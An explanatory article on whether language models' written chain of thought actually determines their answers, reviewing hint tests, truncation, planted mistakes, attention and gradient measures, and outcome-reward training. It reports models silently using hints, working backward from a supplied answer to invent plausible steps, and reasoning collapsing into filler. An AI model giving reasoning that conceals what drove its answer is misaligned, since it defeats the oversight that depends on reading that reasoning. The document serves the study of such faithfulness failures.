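# Can Training Make a Model's Stated Reasoning Carry Its Answer?

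## What does it mean for stated reasoning to carry an answer?

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The model's network runs once over all the text so far and returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an output of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes.

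A chain of thought, or stated reasoning, is the text a model writes between the question and its final answer. For instance, a model asked for a product might write out two partial products and add them before it answers. The model can use this text to compute its answer. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a late layer's result can return to the early layers only as a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the text as working memory that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to use. A shorter calculation may fit inside the forward passes, so that the model can do it without writing out the steps.

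Models that reason at length usually learn to do so through reinforcement learning: the model produces outputs, a program scores them, and an update to the network makes high-scoring outputs more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is right. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described a plain version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question the model wrote 16 outputs. One rule compared the final answer with the known one. Another rule checked that the reasoning stood between the prescribed markers, and no rule looked at what the reasoning contained. The update then compared each output's reward *r* with the rewards of its group:

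advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 12 of the 16 outputs end in the right answer, and count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right output gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. In all twelve right outputs, the same advantage applies to both the reasoning and the answer, regardless of what led to the answer.

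### Two routes from question to answer

A prompt might ask for 47 × 36 and mention that someone guessed 1,682. The product is 1,692, so the guess is wrong by one digit.

In one run, the model writes "47 × 30 = 1,410; 47 × 6 = 282; 1,410 + 282 = 1,692" and takes its answer from the last sum. This reasoning carries the answer because if someone changed the total to 1,702 before the model answered, the model would answer 1,702.

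In another run the model writes the same working, including the total of 1,692, but then answers 1,682, which it copied from the note.

Now suppose the network computes the product internally as it processes the question, then writes the same three lines and answers 1,692. The text is identical to that of the run whose answer came from the sum. But if we change the written total to 1,702, the answer stays at 1,692.

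The causal diagram for these runs has three arrows: from the question to the reasoning, from the reasoning to the answer, and directly from the question to the answer. The direct arrow exists because of attention, which lets a network use information from earlier positions in the text when it produces a token. Those positions include the question, along with anything the network has already worked out there. When the model writes the first digit of its answer, it can use both the total and the note. A shortcut is any route by which the question determines the answer without passing through the stated reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) describes the same structure in terms of mediation analysis, with the reasoning as the mediator. The question's influence through the reasoning is called the indirect effect, and the rest of its influence is the direct effect.

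*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model uses the direct route even when it has correct working, in nearly the experiment above. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now old. It was given two- and three-digit multiplications with correct working, and adding a suggested answer with one digit altered cut its accuracy from 64.2% to 48.8%. On long additions, the same kind of suggestion cut accuracy from 76.8% to 19.8%, while scrambling the numbers in the model's own working made almost no difference. On grade-school word problems, a wrong suggestion had no effect on answers that followed correct working, but scrambling the working cut accuracy from 74.2% to 1.8%. So a single model can follow its reasoning on one task and ignore it on another. Bao and colleagues call the pattern on word problems a causal chain. They call the pattern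 on additions a common cause, because the question shapes both the working and the answer, but the working does not shape the answer. On multiplication, the question shaped both, and the working also shaped the answer.

More recent work examines models' internal states. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activations. Before a model had written any reasoning, the classifiers could predict whether it would rationalise an option favoured by a hint. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, replaced the internal states at the reasoning tokens with states from a run without reasoning. In several small open models, this had almost no specific effect on the answer. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the network may already have copied the relevant information to other positions by the layer where they intervened.

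An outcome reward penalises copying a supplied answer only when that answer is wrong. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with a note saying that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain number. They made the guess correct 75% of the time, so a model that always copied it would get the reward that often without having to multiply.

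### Validity, sufficiency, screening off and necessity

"The reasoning supports the answer" can mean at least four things. P stands for the prompt (the question and any note), C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. Jia and colleagues give short formulas for three of the four meanings. The other, validity, has no formula because it concerns only logic.

Validity means that each stated step follows from the question and the earlier steps. It depends only on the sentences, not on how the network computes its answer. A model could write "36 is even, so the product is even", which is valid, and then answer 1,692 from a multiplication it did not write down. A reader could not work out 1,692 from that sentence, and deleting it would not change the answer. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) draw the same distinction for single steps, separating the earlier steps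 that logically justify a step from those the model relied on to write it. They found that differences between the two sets were only weakly or inconsistently linked to wrong answers, so a high test score is not good evidence that the sets match.

Stated reasoning is sufficient when a reader could recover the answer from it alone, which means that H(A|C) is low. H(A|C), the conditional entropy, measures in bits how uncertain someone who knows the reasoning remains about the answer. It is defined over a population of runs. For example, many prompts might all ask for 47 × 36 but each include one of four guesses, all equally common. If the model writes the same correct working every time and then copies the guess as its answer, someone who sees only the working faces four equally likely answers, so H(A|C) is 2 bits. If the model always answers with the total from its working, H(A|C) is zero.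 Reasoning can be sufficient without being valid, as in "40 × 40 = 1,600, and 92 more makes 1,692", which states the answer but doesn't justify adding 92.

Screening off means that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the stated reasoning is known. The information it adds, measured in bits, is the conditional mutual information I(P;A|C), which must therefore be near zero. Jia and colleagues call this property completeness. The four copied guesses are far from complete, since the prompt supplies both of the missing bits. Completeness can also hold trivially. If a model writes something irrelevant and then answers with a random number, neither the reasoning nor the prompt helps predict the answer, so I(P;A|C) is zero.

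Jia and colleagues describe their three properties as logically independent, but perfect sufficiency implies screening off, because the prompt cannot remove more uncertainty than the working leaves: I(P;A|C) ≤ H(A|C). Sufficiency can hold without screening off only if it is approximate, or if the judge is an outside reader whose guesses need not match the model's behaviour. Approximate sufficiency is the realistic case. Suppose five of a hundred prompts for 47 × 36 carry a note with 1,682, and the model always writes correct working but copies the note whenever there is one. H(A|C) is then about 0.29 bits, and someone who trusts the working predicts the answer 95 times in 100. They are wrong on all five prompts with the note, and the prompt accounts for all the remaining uncertainty.

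Necessity means that changing the stated reasoning changes the model's answer. Transcripts alone cannot establish this, so someone has to edit the text and run the model again. Necessity can also hold by itself. A model might take the first two digits of its answer from its working and the last two from the note. If it answers 1,682, changing the total in the working to 1,792 changes the answer to 1,782, and changing the note to 1,675 instead changes the answer to 1,675. The working affects the answer, but it doesn't screen off the question or let a reader recover the answer. A model could also write in a private shorthand that determines its answer but that no one else can understand.

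*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these properties in terms of conditional independence. The reasoning is idle if, given the question, the answer is independent of the reasoning. It is self-contained if, given the reasoning, the answer is independent of the question. Idle reasoning can still be easy to check, and reasoning the model uses can be too vague to check.

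Here are the results of the 47 × 36 runs and of one more run, in which the note leads the model to write a false line of working.

| Run | Valid steps | Reader can recover the answer | Question screened off | Answer follows edits to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer taken from the sum | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Correct working, answer copied from the note | yes | no | no | no |
| Product computed silently, valid working written afterwards | yes | yes | yes | no |
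| Model writes 47 × 6 = 272 to reach 1,682, then answers from that total | no | yes | yes | yes |

The silent product example shows that screening off does not rule out a shortcut. The question determined the answer directly, but because the text contains the same number, the question adds no information about the answer once the text is known. Only editing the text can show whether the answer depends on it.

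The run with the false line resembles a case in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A prompt asks for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm and includes the false hint that 5 + 12 + 13 = 32. The correct answer is 30 cm, but a model may copy the hint into its last step and conclude 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues count this as a conclusion that does not depend on its reasoning. Under the definition of necessity used above, it may well depend on it, because the answer follows the text. The problem is in the earlier step, where the hint shaped the text.

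### A record of the whole computation

A fifth, more demanding property is that the text records everything the network did to reach the answer. The other four concern how the prompt, the text and the answer relate, or how the steps in the text relate to one another. A complete record would also have to cover what happened inside each forward pass and why the model wrote these steps rather than others.

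Even a single step of stated reasoning can leave out how the model computed its result. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path approximates the sum, another works out the last digit, and the network combines the two into 95. When asked how it got the result, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1. It gave that explanation after the answer, but a chain of thought can also omit the computation behind a step. The line "47 × 6 = 282" states a result without the operations that produced it, and Anthropic says that billions of computations lie behind each word a model writes.

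Reasoning can have the other four properties and still omit something that matters. Suppose the note had given the correct product, 1,692. The model computes 1,410, silently subtracts it from the number in the note, gets 282, and writes "47 × 6 = 282". Every line is valid, a reader can recover the answer, the question adds nothing to the text, and editing the total changes the answer. But the text doesn't show that the 282 came from the note. With the original note, the same procedure yields 272 and the wrong answer. Anthropic found that when its model was given a hint about the answer to a cosine it could not easily calculate, it sometimes worked backward in this way to find intermediate steps that would lead to that answer.

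Few researchers ask for a complete record. Barez and colleagues require an explanation to identify the causally important factors and how they combine, and accept that it leaves out the rest. By that standard, the explanation can omit the silent arithmetic behind a correct 282, but it must mention the note. Korbak and colleagues ask for even less. They want to use the text as one of several layers of safety monitoring, and they expect it to be incomplete.

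The methods for binding answers to reasoning differ in what they change or check. Process supervision scores individual steps, which encourages validity. Training against shortcuts changes the reward or the update so that the model gains less from answers that bypass the text. A bottleneck withholds the question from the part of the system that produces the answer, so that part must rely on the stated reasoning. Checking during generation lets a checker reject a step before later steps build on it. A machine-checked proof puts every inference into a formal language so that a program can confirm it, but does not show how the model found the proof. A certificate lets a simple program confirm the answer itself, whatever the stated reasoning contains. An execution proof establishes cryptographically that a given model produced a given output from a given input, so it covers the whole computation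 but does not make it readable.

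## How can one test whether an answer depends on the reasoning?

A transcript alone cannot show whether an answer depends on the reasoning, so one has to change something and check whether the answer changes too. The simplest thing to change is how much of the reasoning the model has in its context when it answers.

### Cutting the reasoning short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence, asked for an immediate answer, and counted how often it matched the answer given after the full reasoning. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. They took the lower figure as a sign that the answer was already determined before the reasoning was written. To compare models of different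 sizes, they used a test that needs less computation, measuring the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of one with 175 billion, and they concluded that larger models tend to rely less on their written reasoning.

But two answers can agree simply because both are right. On the easiest science set, the large model scored 96% both with and without reasoning, so its two answers could differ on at most 8% of the questions, whether or not it used its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three open model families. After they corrected for some models' tendency to favour a particular letter in multiple-choice questions, the score correlated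 closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74). Even a model that could have answered without its reasoning may have used it.

Yu and colleagues turned truncation into a graded measure, which they call Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). They cut the text after every token and record how probable the model now finds the answer it eventually gave. If *p*ₖ is that probability after the first *k* of *T* tokens, then

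CIR = (1/*T*) × [JS(*p*₁, *p*_T) + JS(*p*₂, *p*_T) + … + JS(*p*_T, *p*_T)]

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the eventual answer or anything else, so

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2

where H(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability *p*. JS is 0 when the two probabilities are equal, and at most 1.

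Here are two invented runs on 47 × 36, with five cuts instead of one per token. The answer settles almost immediately in one run and only near the end in the other.

| Share of text kept | Settled early: probability of 1,692 | JS | Settled late: probability of 1,692 | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.022 | 0.10 | 0.690 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.690 |
| 60% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.690 |
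| 80% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.256 |
| 100% | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.005** | | **0.465** |

CIR can be low even when the answer depends on the reasoning text. Suppose a model does the multiplication correctly in the first tenth of its text and spends the rest checking it. Once the model has written the result, cutting the checks doesn't change the answer, so CIR can't exceed about 0.1. Yu and colleagues would count that as low, even though the model took its answer from the written calculation.

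CIR also doesn't measure whether anyone else could follow the text. For that, Yu and colleagues use a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). They delete the final answer from the chain of thought C, which leaves C′, and ask a second model for the answer twice, once with the prompt P and once without it:

SR = 1 if reader(P, C′) = reader(C′), and 0 otherwise

Despite its name, SR is closer to screening off than to sufficiency as defined above, because it measures whether the prompt adds anything once the second model has the text. The formula compares the second model's two answers with each other, not with the first model's answer. If the first model writes correct working and then copies 1,682 from the note, a competent second model will probably answer 1,692 both times, which gives an SR of 1. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, since text can score well with steps missing.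 A model could also raise its score by restating the question in its reasoning, so they added a stricter version that removes restatements.

### Changing the content of the reasoning

Cutting the reasoning short removes both words and computation, because each token takes another forward pass. To separate the two effects, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. Accuracy did not rise above the level without reasoning, so extra forward passes alone did not explain why reasoning helped this model. To test whether the original wording carried a hidden code, they also had a language model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly every task. This makes a code in the choice of words unlikely, but a code in the order of the steps or the choice of facts could survive rewording.

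Planting a mistake in the reasoning tests more directly whether the answer depends on it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had solved correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. They sorted 21,238 continuations from Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, into three groups: those in which the mistake spread to the answer, those in which the model pointed out the mistake and recovered, and those in which it carried on correctly without comment.

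Jia and Mu planted mistakes in a model's reasoning and measured how often they spread to the answer. This happened in 3.9% of continuations on grade-school word problems, 22.3% on a broad set of exam questions, and 40.9% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Because the tasks called for different kinds of mistake, the researchers also planted altered numbers in harder multi-step arithmetic, where 64.5% spread. They conclude that the model's answer depends on its reasoning on hard tasks but not on easy ones.

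A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even if editing that reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose someone changes a line of the working for 47 × 36 to "47 × 6 = 272" and lets the model continue. One model has already computed the product internally and writes 1,692. Another reads the false line, writes "that should be 282", adds 1,410 and 282, and answers from the new total. A test that looks only at final answers scores both as independent of their text, even though the second model took its answer from the text after repairing it. Then editing the repaired total would distinguish the two models.

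A model can also repair an error without saying so. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that calculates a hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The model corrected the length somewhere outside the text, but the perimeter may still have come from the written sum. Jia and Mu would count this as a silent bypass, and most of the grade-school continuations fell into that group. Those continuations bypassed the planted step, but not necessarily the steps written after it.

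Open and silent recovery are hard to tell apart. Jia and Mu had a language model label the continuations under four versions of its instructions. Among continuations that reached the right answer despite the mistake, the share labelled silent ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of mistakes that spread was the same under all four versions, and two human annotators agreed on whether the mistake had spread in each of 500 cases.

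A planted mistake can also make a model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. Jia and Mu sometimes alter the reasoning so that it confidently states a wrong answer or rules out the right one. A model that follows such a sentence is responding to text that someone else wrote, and might have relied less on its own.

One can remove one sentence of the reasoning at a time and see whether the answer changes, which avoids adding anything false. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this test on 16 models. For OpenAI's o4-mini, removing a sentence changed the answer 74–88% of the time on five of six tasks. For Kimi-K2.5, on grade-school mathematics, the answer changed about 1% of the time. Yet Kimi got 96% of these problems right when it could reason and 2% when it had to answer directly. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding, meaning that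 the model needs to write steps but the particular steps are interchangeable.

Redundancy could produce the same numbers. If a text states the total twice, deleting either sentence leaves the other, so the answer changes only if both are deleted. Removing one sentence at a time would then give a necessity of zero even for a model that depends completely on its text. Kimi could usually recover its answer from any one sentence alone, which fits this explanation but would also fit a model that works out the missing steps again.

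### Planting a hint in the question

The other common approach is to change the prompt rather than the reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced it in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that option on new questions without ever mentioning the position in their explanations, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

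In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length with six kinds of hint. In the cases where a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned that the model had used the hint. It did about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open models. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted option. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size did little to predict it. The acknowledgment rate was 79.4% when the hint was a leaked answer key, but only 35.5% when it was a claim that the model had given the same answer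 in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on how a hint is worded and on what counts as admitting it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice Chen and colleagues' figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging was probably more lenient, and the model may have changed. Young also ran two classifiers over the same answers. One, a language model that looked for signs that the reasoning relied on the hint, found acknowledgment in 69.7% of cases. The other accepted set phrases first and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models, and it found acknowledgment in 82.6%. For hints attributed to a Stanford professor, the two rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Models evidently mention the professor much more often than they say the professor's opinion decided their answer.

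Hint tests also miss some of a hint's influence. If a hint points to the option the model would have chosen anyway, the answer doesn't change and the case is excluded. Yet models may be least likely to mention correct hints. Young cites work by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Does silence about a hint mean the reasoning is idle?

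Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from hint tests. On three small open models, they reproduced the usual result that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced the entire reasoning with three dots in the cases where the hint went unmentioned. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one 60% did. Where the answer changed, the model was using its reasoning, even though the reasoning left out the hint.

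Their best evidence separates the two routes by which a hint can act. Let *p*(prompt, reasoning) be the probability of the hinted answer. "Plain" marks the version without the hint, and "hinted" the version with it:

direct effect = *p*(hinted prompt, plain reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, plain reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(plain prompt, hinted reasoning) − *p*(plain prompt, plain reasoning)

For instance, a model might give 1,682 a probability of 0.02 after a plain prompt and its usual working. Adding the note but keeping that working raises the probability to 0.10, a direct effect of 0.08. Leaving the note out but inserting the working the model wrote when it saw the note, which includes the false line "47 × 6 = 272", raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.70, an indirect effect of 0.68. The note therefore acted mainly through the working, even though the working never mentions it.

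With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all of their small models and tasks, often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was usually larger when the prompt contained the answer in a metadata tag, while the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked the hinted option.

Another of Zaman and Srivastava's arguments is weaker. They sampled many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. For one model and the professor hint, this chance came close to 90% at *k* = 16, which they take as a sign that single texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also reach 89% after 16 tries. For the other two hints, the chance barely rose with *k*. They take this as evidence against a random explanation, but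 a mention rate near zero would produce the same result. Users also normally read one response, not sixteen. The language model that detected mentions was poor, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, although the tests on responses that didn't mention the hint gave similar results when restricted to texts without any of the hint's words.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The two sides are partly talking about different properties. Zaman and Srivastava are right that silence about a hint does not show that the text has no effect on the answer, as the run with the false line illustrates. But an indirect effect doesn't much help someone who wants to know why the model answered 1,682, because the note influenced the answer through text that hid that influence.

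### Masking attention and comparing gradients

Hints and planted mistakes have to be designed separately for each task. Jia and colleagues looked for measures that work on any transcript, by going inside the network. One pair uses attention masks, which stop the answer tokens from reading a chosen part of the earlier text. D below is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the masked distribution predicts answers drawn from the full one:

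KL-DE = D(answer given P and C ‖ answer given C)

KL-Nec = D(answer given P and C ‖ answer given P)

A high KL-DE means that blocking the prompt changes the answer, so there is a direct route from the prompt to the answer, while a high KL-Nec means that blocking the reasoning changes the answer. Masking the prompt blocks less information than the formula suggests, because the network had access to the prompt while it processed the reasoning tokens. Its internal states at those tokens can hold information that isn't in the written reasoning, and the network can still use that information to produce the answer.

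The other pair uses gradients. For each token, Jia and colleagues compute how strongly a tiny change in the token's internal representation would affect the loss on the answer. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share. These measures are quick to compute, but they only measure sensitivity to tiny changes, and the network may respond quite differently to a larger one, such as replacing 1,692 with 1,702. The shares also depend on length. If every token mattered equally, reasoning ten times as long as the prompt would get about ten times the prompt's share.

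To check the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two open models hinted questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They kept the cases where the hint changed the answer, and four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. By their judgment, it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful, as did a measure of how uncertain an outside model remained about the answer after reading the reasoning. KL-Nec instead ranked DeepSeek as more faithful.

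Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is unreliable and that gradients should be the main measure. Their evidence is weak because they compared only two models, so a measure that ranked them at random would be right half the time. They also judged the measures by how often each model acknowledged the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava dispute that acknowledgment is a sign of dependence. Qwen might have mentioned hints more often while relying less on its written reasoning, in which case KL-Nec ranked the models correctly.

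The evidence against the divergences is better when a model is almost certain of its answer, as models often are after reinforcement learning. The divergence then depends almost entirely on how small a probability the masked model gives that answer. A probability of 1 in 100 gives 6.6 bits and 1 in 10,000 gives 13.3 bits, although the masked model is unlikely to give the answer in either case. In a model trained to repair code, Jia and colleagues found that KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty, while Grad-DE changed more smoothly. Later work uses several of these measures as training rewards or to judge the results of training, so their flaws affect that work too.

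### Computation that these tests cannot reach

Cutting the text, planting a mistake or removing a sentence can't distinguish two networks that give identical answers to every question under every possible edit to the reasoning, even if they compute those answers differently. One might multiply digit by digit, while the other combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds. Masks and gradients are applied inside the network, but they only measure how much the answer draws on each part of the text, not what the network does with it.

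Editing the text also breaks its link to the process that produced it. If changing 282 to 272 changes the answer, the answer depends on that number, but the edit doesn't show whether the model got 282 by multiplying or by working backward from the note. Jia and Mu therefore limit their claims to the step from text to answer. Lanham and colleagues could not independently observe their model's internal reasoning, so they could not tell whether they had tested for every way a text might mislead.

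Barez and colleagues say that only methods that examine the network's internals can detect a memorised shortcut behind coherent reasoning. The most conclusive of these methods trace individual computations through the network. Jia and Mu say this tracing is laborious and has so far been limited to individual examples.

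## Does rewarding only correct answers make the reasoning matter?

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, but it can still favour reasoning if reasoning makes correct answers more likely. Suppose that in a group of 16 outputs, half work through the problem and half give only a vague sentence before answering. If six of the worked outputs and two of the vague ones are right, each right output gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. The worked outputs then total +4 and the vague ones −4, so the update makes the model more likely to work through the problem. If four of each are right, both totals are zero and the update doesn't favour working through the problem. If the model makes so many mistakes in its working that only two worked outputs are right, against six vague ones, the update makes it less likely to work through the problem.

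### Forty puzzles before and after training

Yu and colleagues studied this in practice using small models that could follow instructions but had not yet been trained this way: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion. They took the problems from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 kinds of puzzle, each with a program that scores answers from 0 to 1. They picked 40 kinds that the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model solved sometimes but not reliably, and trained on 20,000 examples of each. Before and after training, they measured CIR, which is high when the answer settles late in the text, and SR, which is high when a second model gives the same answer with and without the question.

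For the 3-billion-parameter model, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17. Eighteen tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1, which means that cutting the reasoning short almost anywhere made little difference to the answer. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. SR fell on 63% of the tasks where accuracy rose by less than 50 points, and both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than that. The 1.5-billion model did worse, ending low on both measures for most tasks. In the 7-billion model, SR generally rose, but CIR stayed near zero on some tasks.

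Many of the samples that Yu and colleagues print contain no calculation, so these low scores don't all come from models that calculate early and then check their work. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model restated the rules, wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, and then answered without showing any deduction. On another number puzzle, the Llama model's entire reasoning became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

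Results were better on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But the reasoning could still be invalid. One problem asks for the area of the region where *y* ≥ |*x*| and *y* ≤ 3 − |*x*|. This is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trained model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), which happens to have the same area. A reader can recover 4.5 from this text, and an outcome reward gives it full reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that training small reasoning models on outcomes alone increased the number of unfaithful steps in reasoning that led to correct answers.

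### Training the same models to answer directly

If a model doesn't use its reasoning, it should learn just as well without any. Yu and colleagues tested this by repeating the training, changing only the prompt so that the model answered immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, its final accuracy was on average 0.053 lower than the direct-answer model's. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 0.18. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) found a similar result for models that search for information before answering. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.422 when allowed to answer directly and 0.403 when instructed to reason first.

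Yu and colleagues conclude that models can solve many of these puzzles without reasoning. Their control experiment supports a narrower claim, that the reasoning these models learned to write did not help. Their next experiment shows that better reasoning did help.

### Starting from worked examples

The researchers took eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, including sudoku, rotating a matrix and counting the 1s in a binary number. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They then fine-tuned the small model to reproduce the reasoning, but not the final answers, from 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions before running the usual reinforcement learning.

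| Worked solutions | CIR after training | SR after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without worked solutions but reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of them, so reasoning was useful on these tasks. With only an outcome reward, the model had converged on answering directly and was wrong most of the time, probably because its own attempts at reasoning were too poor to earn more reward than direct answers did.

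In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on outcomes alone also stopped reasoning partway through training. It repeated three or four stock sentences and still received the reward for using the right format. Models first trained on written reasoning kept producing coherent text under the same update rule. Under a different rule, their reasoning still shrank, so training on written reasoning first does not fully prevent the problem.

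### Adding dependence to the reward

The second remedy needs no expert solutions. Yu and colleagues added one of their measures to the reward:

reward = outcome score + weight × CIR

or the same with SR in place of CIR. To save computation, they calculated CIR from ten cuts instead of one per token. For SR, they used GPT-4o-mini as the second model and sampled four outputs per question instead of eight.

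Adding either CIR or SR to the outcome reward generally raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same as with the outcome reward alone. Three more runs with the CIR reward gave the same result for accuracy, although the model trained only on outcomes learned faster at first. The SR runs required too much compute to repeat. Neither reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model started near zero, since neither provides information about how to solve the problem.

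SR also rose on the stricter version that removes restatements of the question, so copying the question doesn't explain the whole gain.

Neither measure rewards valid reasoning. With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with an SR of 1 earns as much as a right answer with an SR of 0. In one sample, the SR-trained model had to find the fewest swaps that would make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It counted ten swaps for each of two possible patterns, then answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps". A reader can recover the −1 from this text, even though it doesn't follow from the swap counts. On the same kind of puzzle, the CIR-trained model wrote two lists of about twenty numbers each, with no derivation, and then answered 557.

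CIR has another weakness as a reward. A model might compute 1,692 internally but learn to give that answer only once its text contains the number. Its CIR would rise, and its answer would depend on the text, since changing the number would change the answer, but the text still wouldn't show how the model multiplied.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that outcome training often made reasoning less faithful in models that answer questions about images. When the researchers gave credit only for correct answers supported by consistent reasoning, training collapsed onto shortcuts. They conclude that this kind of reward needs a model that can already tell valid signals from invalid ones.

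### Evidence that outcome training can help

Other experiments found improvements without an added reward. In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, rewarding only outcomes. They tested the model on six tasks before and after training, replacing its reasoning with random reasoning in one test and adding a wrong suggestion to the question in the other. The table shows the accuracy lost in each test as a share of the largest possible loss.

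| Task | Random reasoning | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 69.3% → 93.8% | 7.2% → 20.4% |
| Multiplication | 72.3% → 72.4% | 6.3% → 9.0% |
| Competition mathematics | 90.2% → 72.9% | 13.1% → 0% |
| Logic: ProofWriter | 49.9% → 39.2% | 11.2% → 1.5% |
| Logic: FOLIO | 58.1% → 46.0% | 3.8% → 0% |
| Logic: LogiQA | 27.3% → 27.7% | 3.1% → 1.9% |
| **Average** | **61.2% → 58.7%** | **7.5% → 5.5%** |

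Fu and colleagues count a task as an ideal causal chain if the reasoning has a statistically significant effect on the answer and the suggestion does not. The number of ideal tasks rose from one to four. The average effect of the reasoning fell slightly, so the improvement came from weaker shortcuts from the suggestion to the answer. The count also exaggerates small changes and can miss large ones. LogiQA became ideal when the suggestion's effect dropped by 1.2 percentage points. On addition, the suggestion's effect nearly tripled, but the count didn't change because addition was already outside the ideal group.

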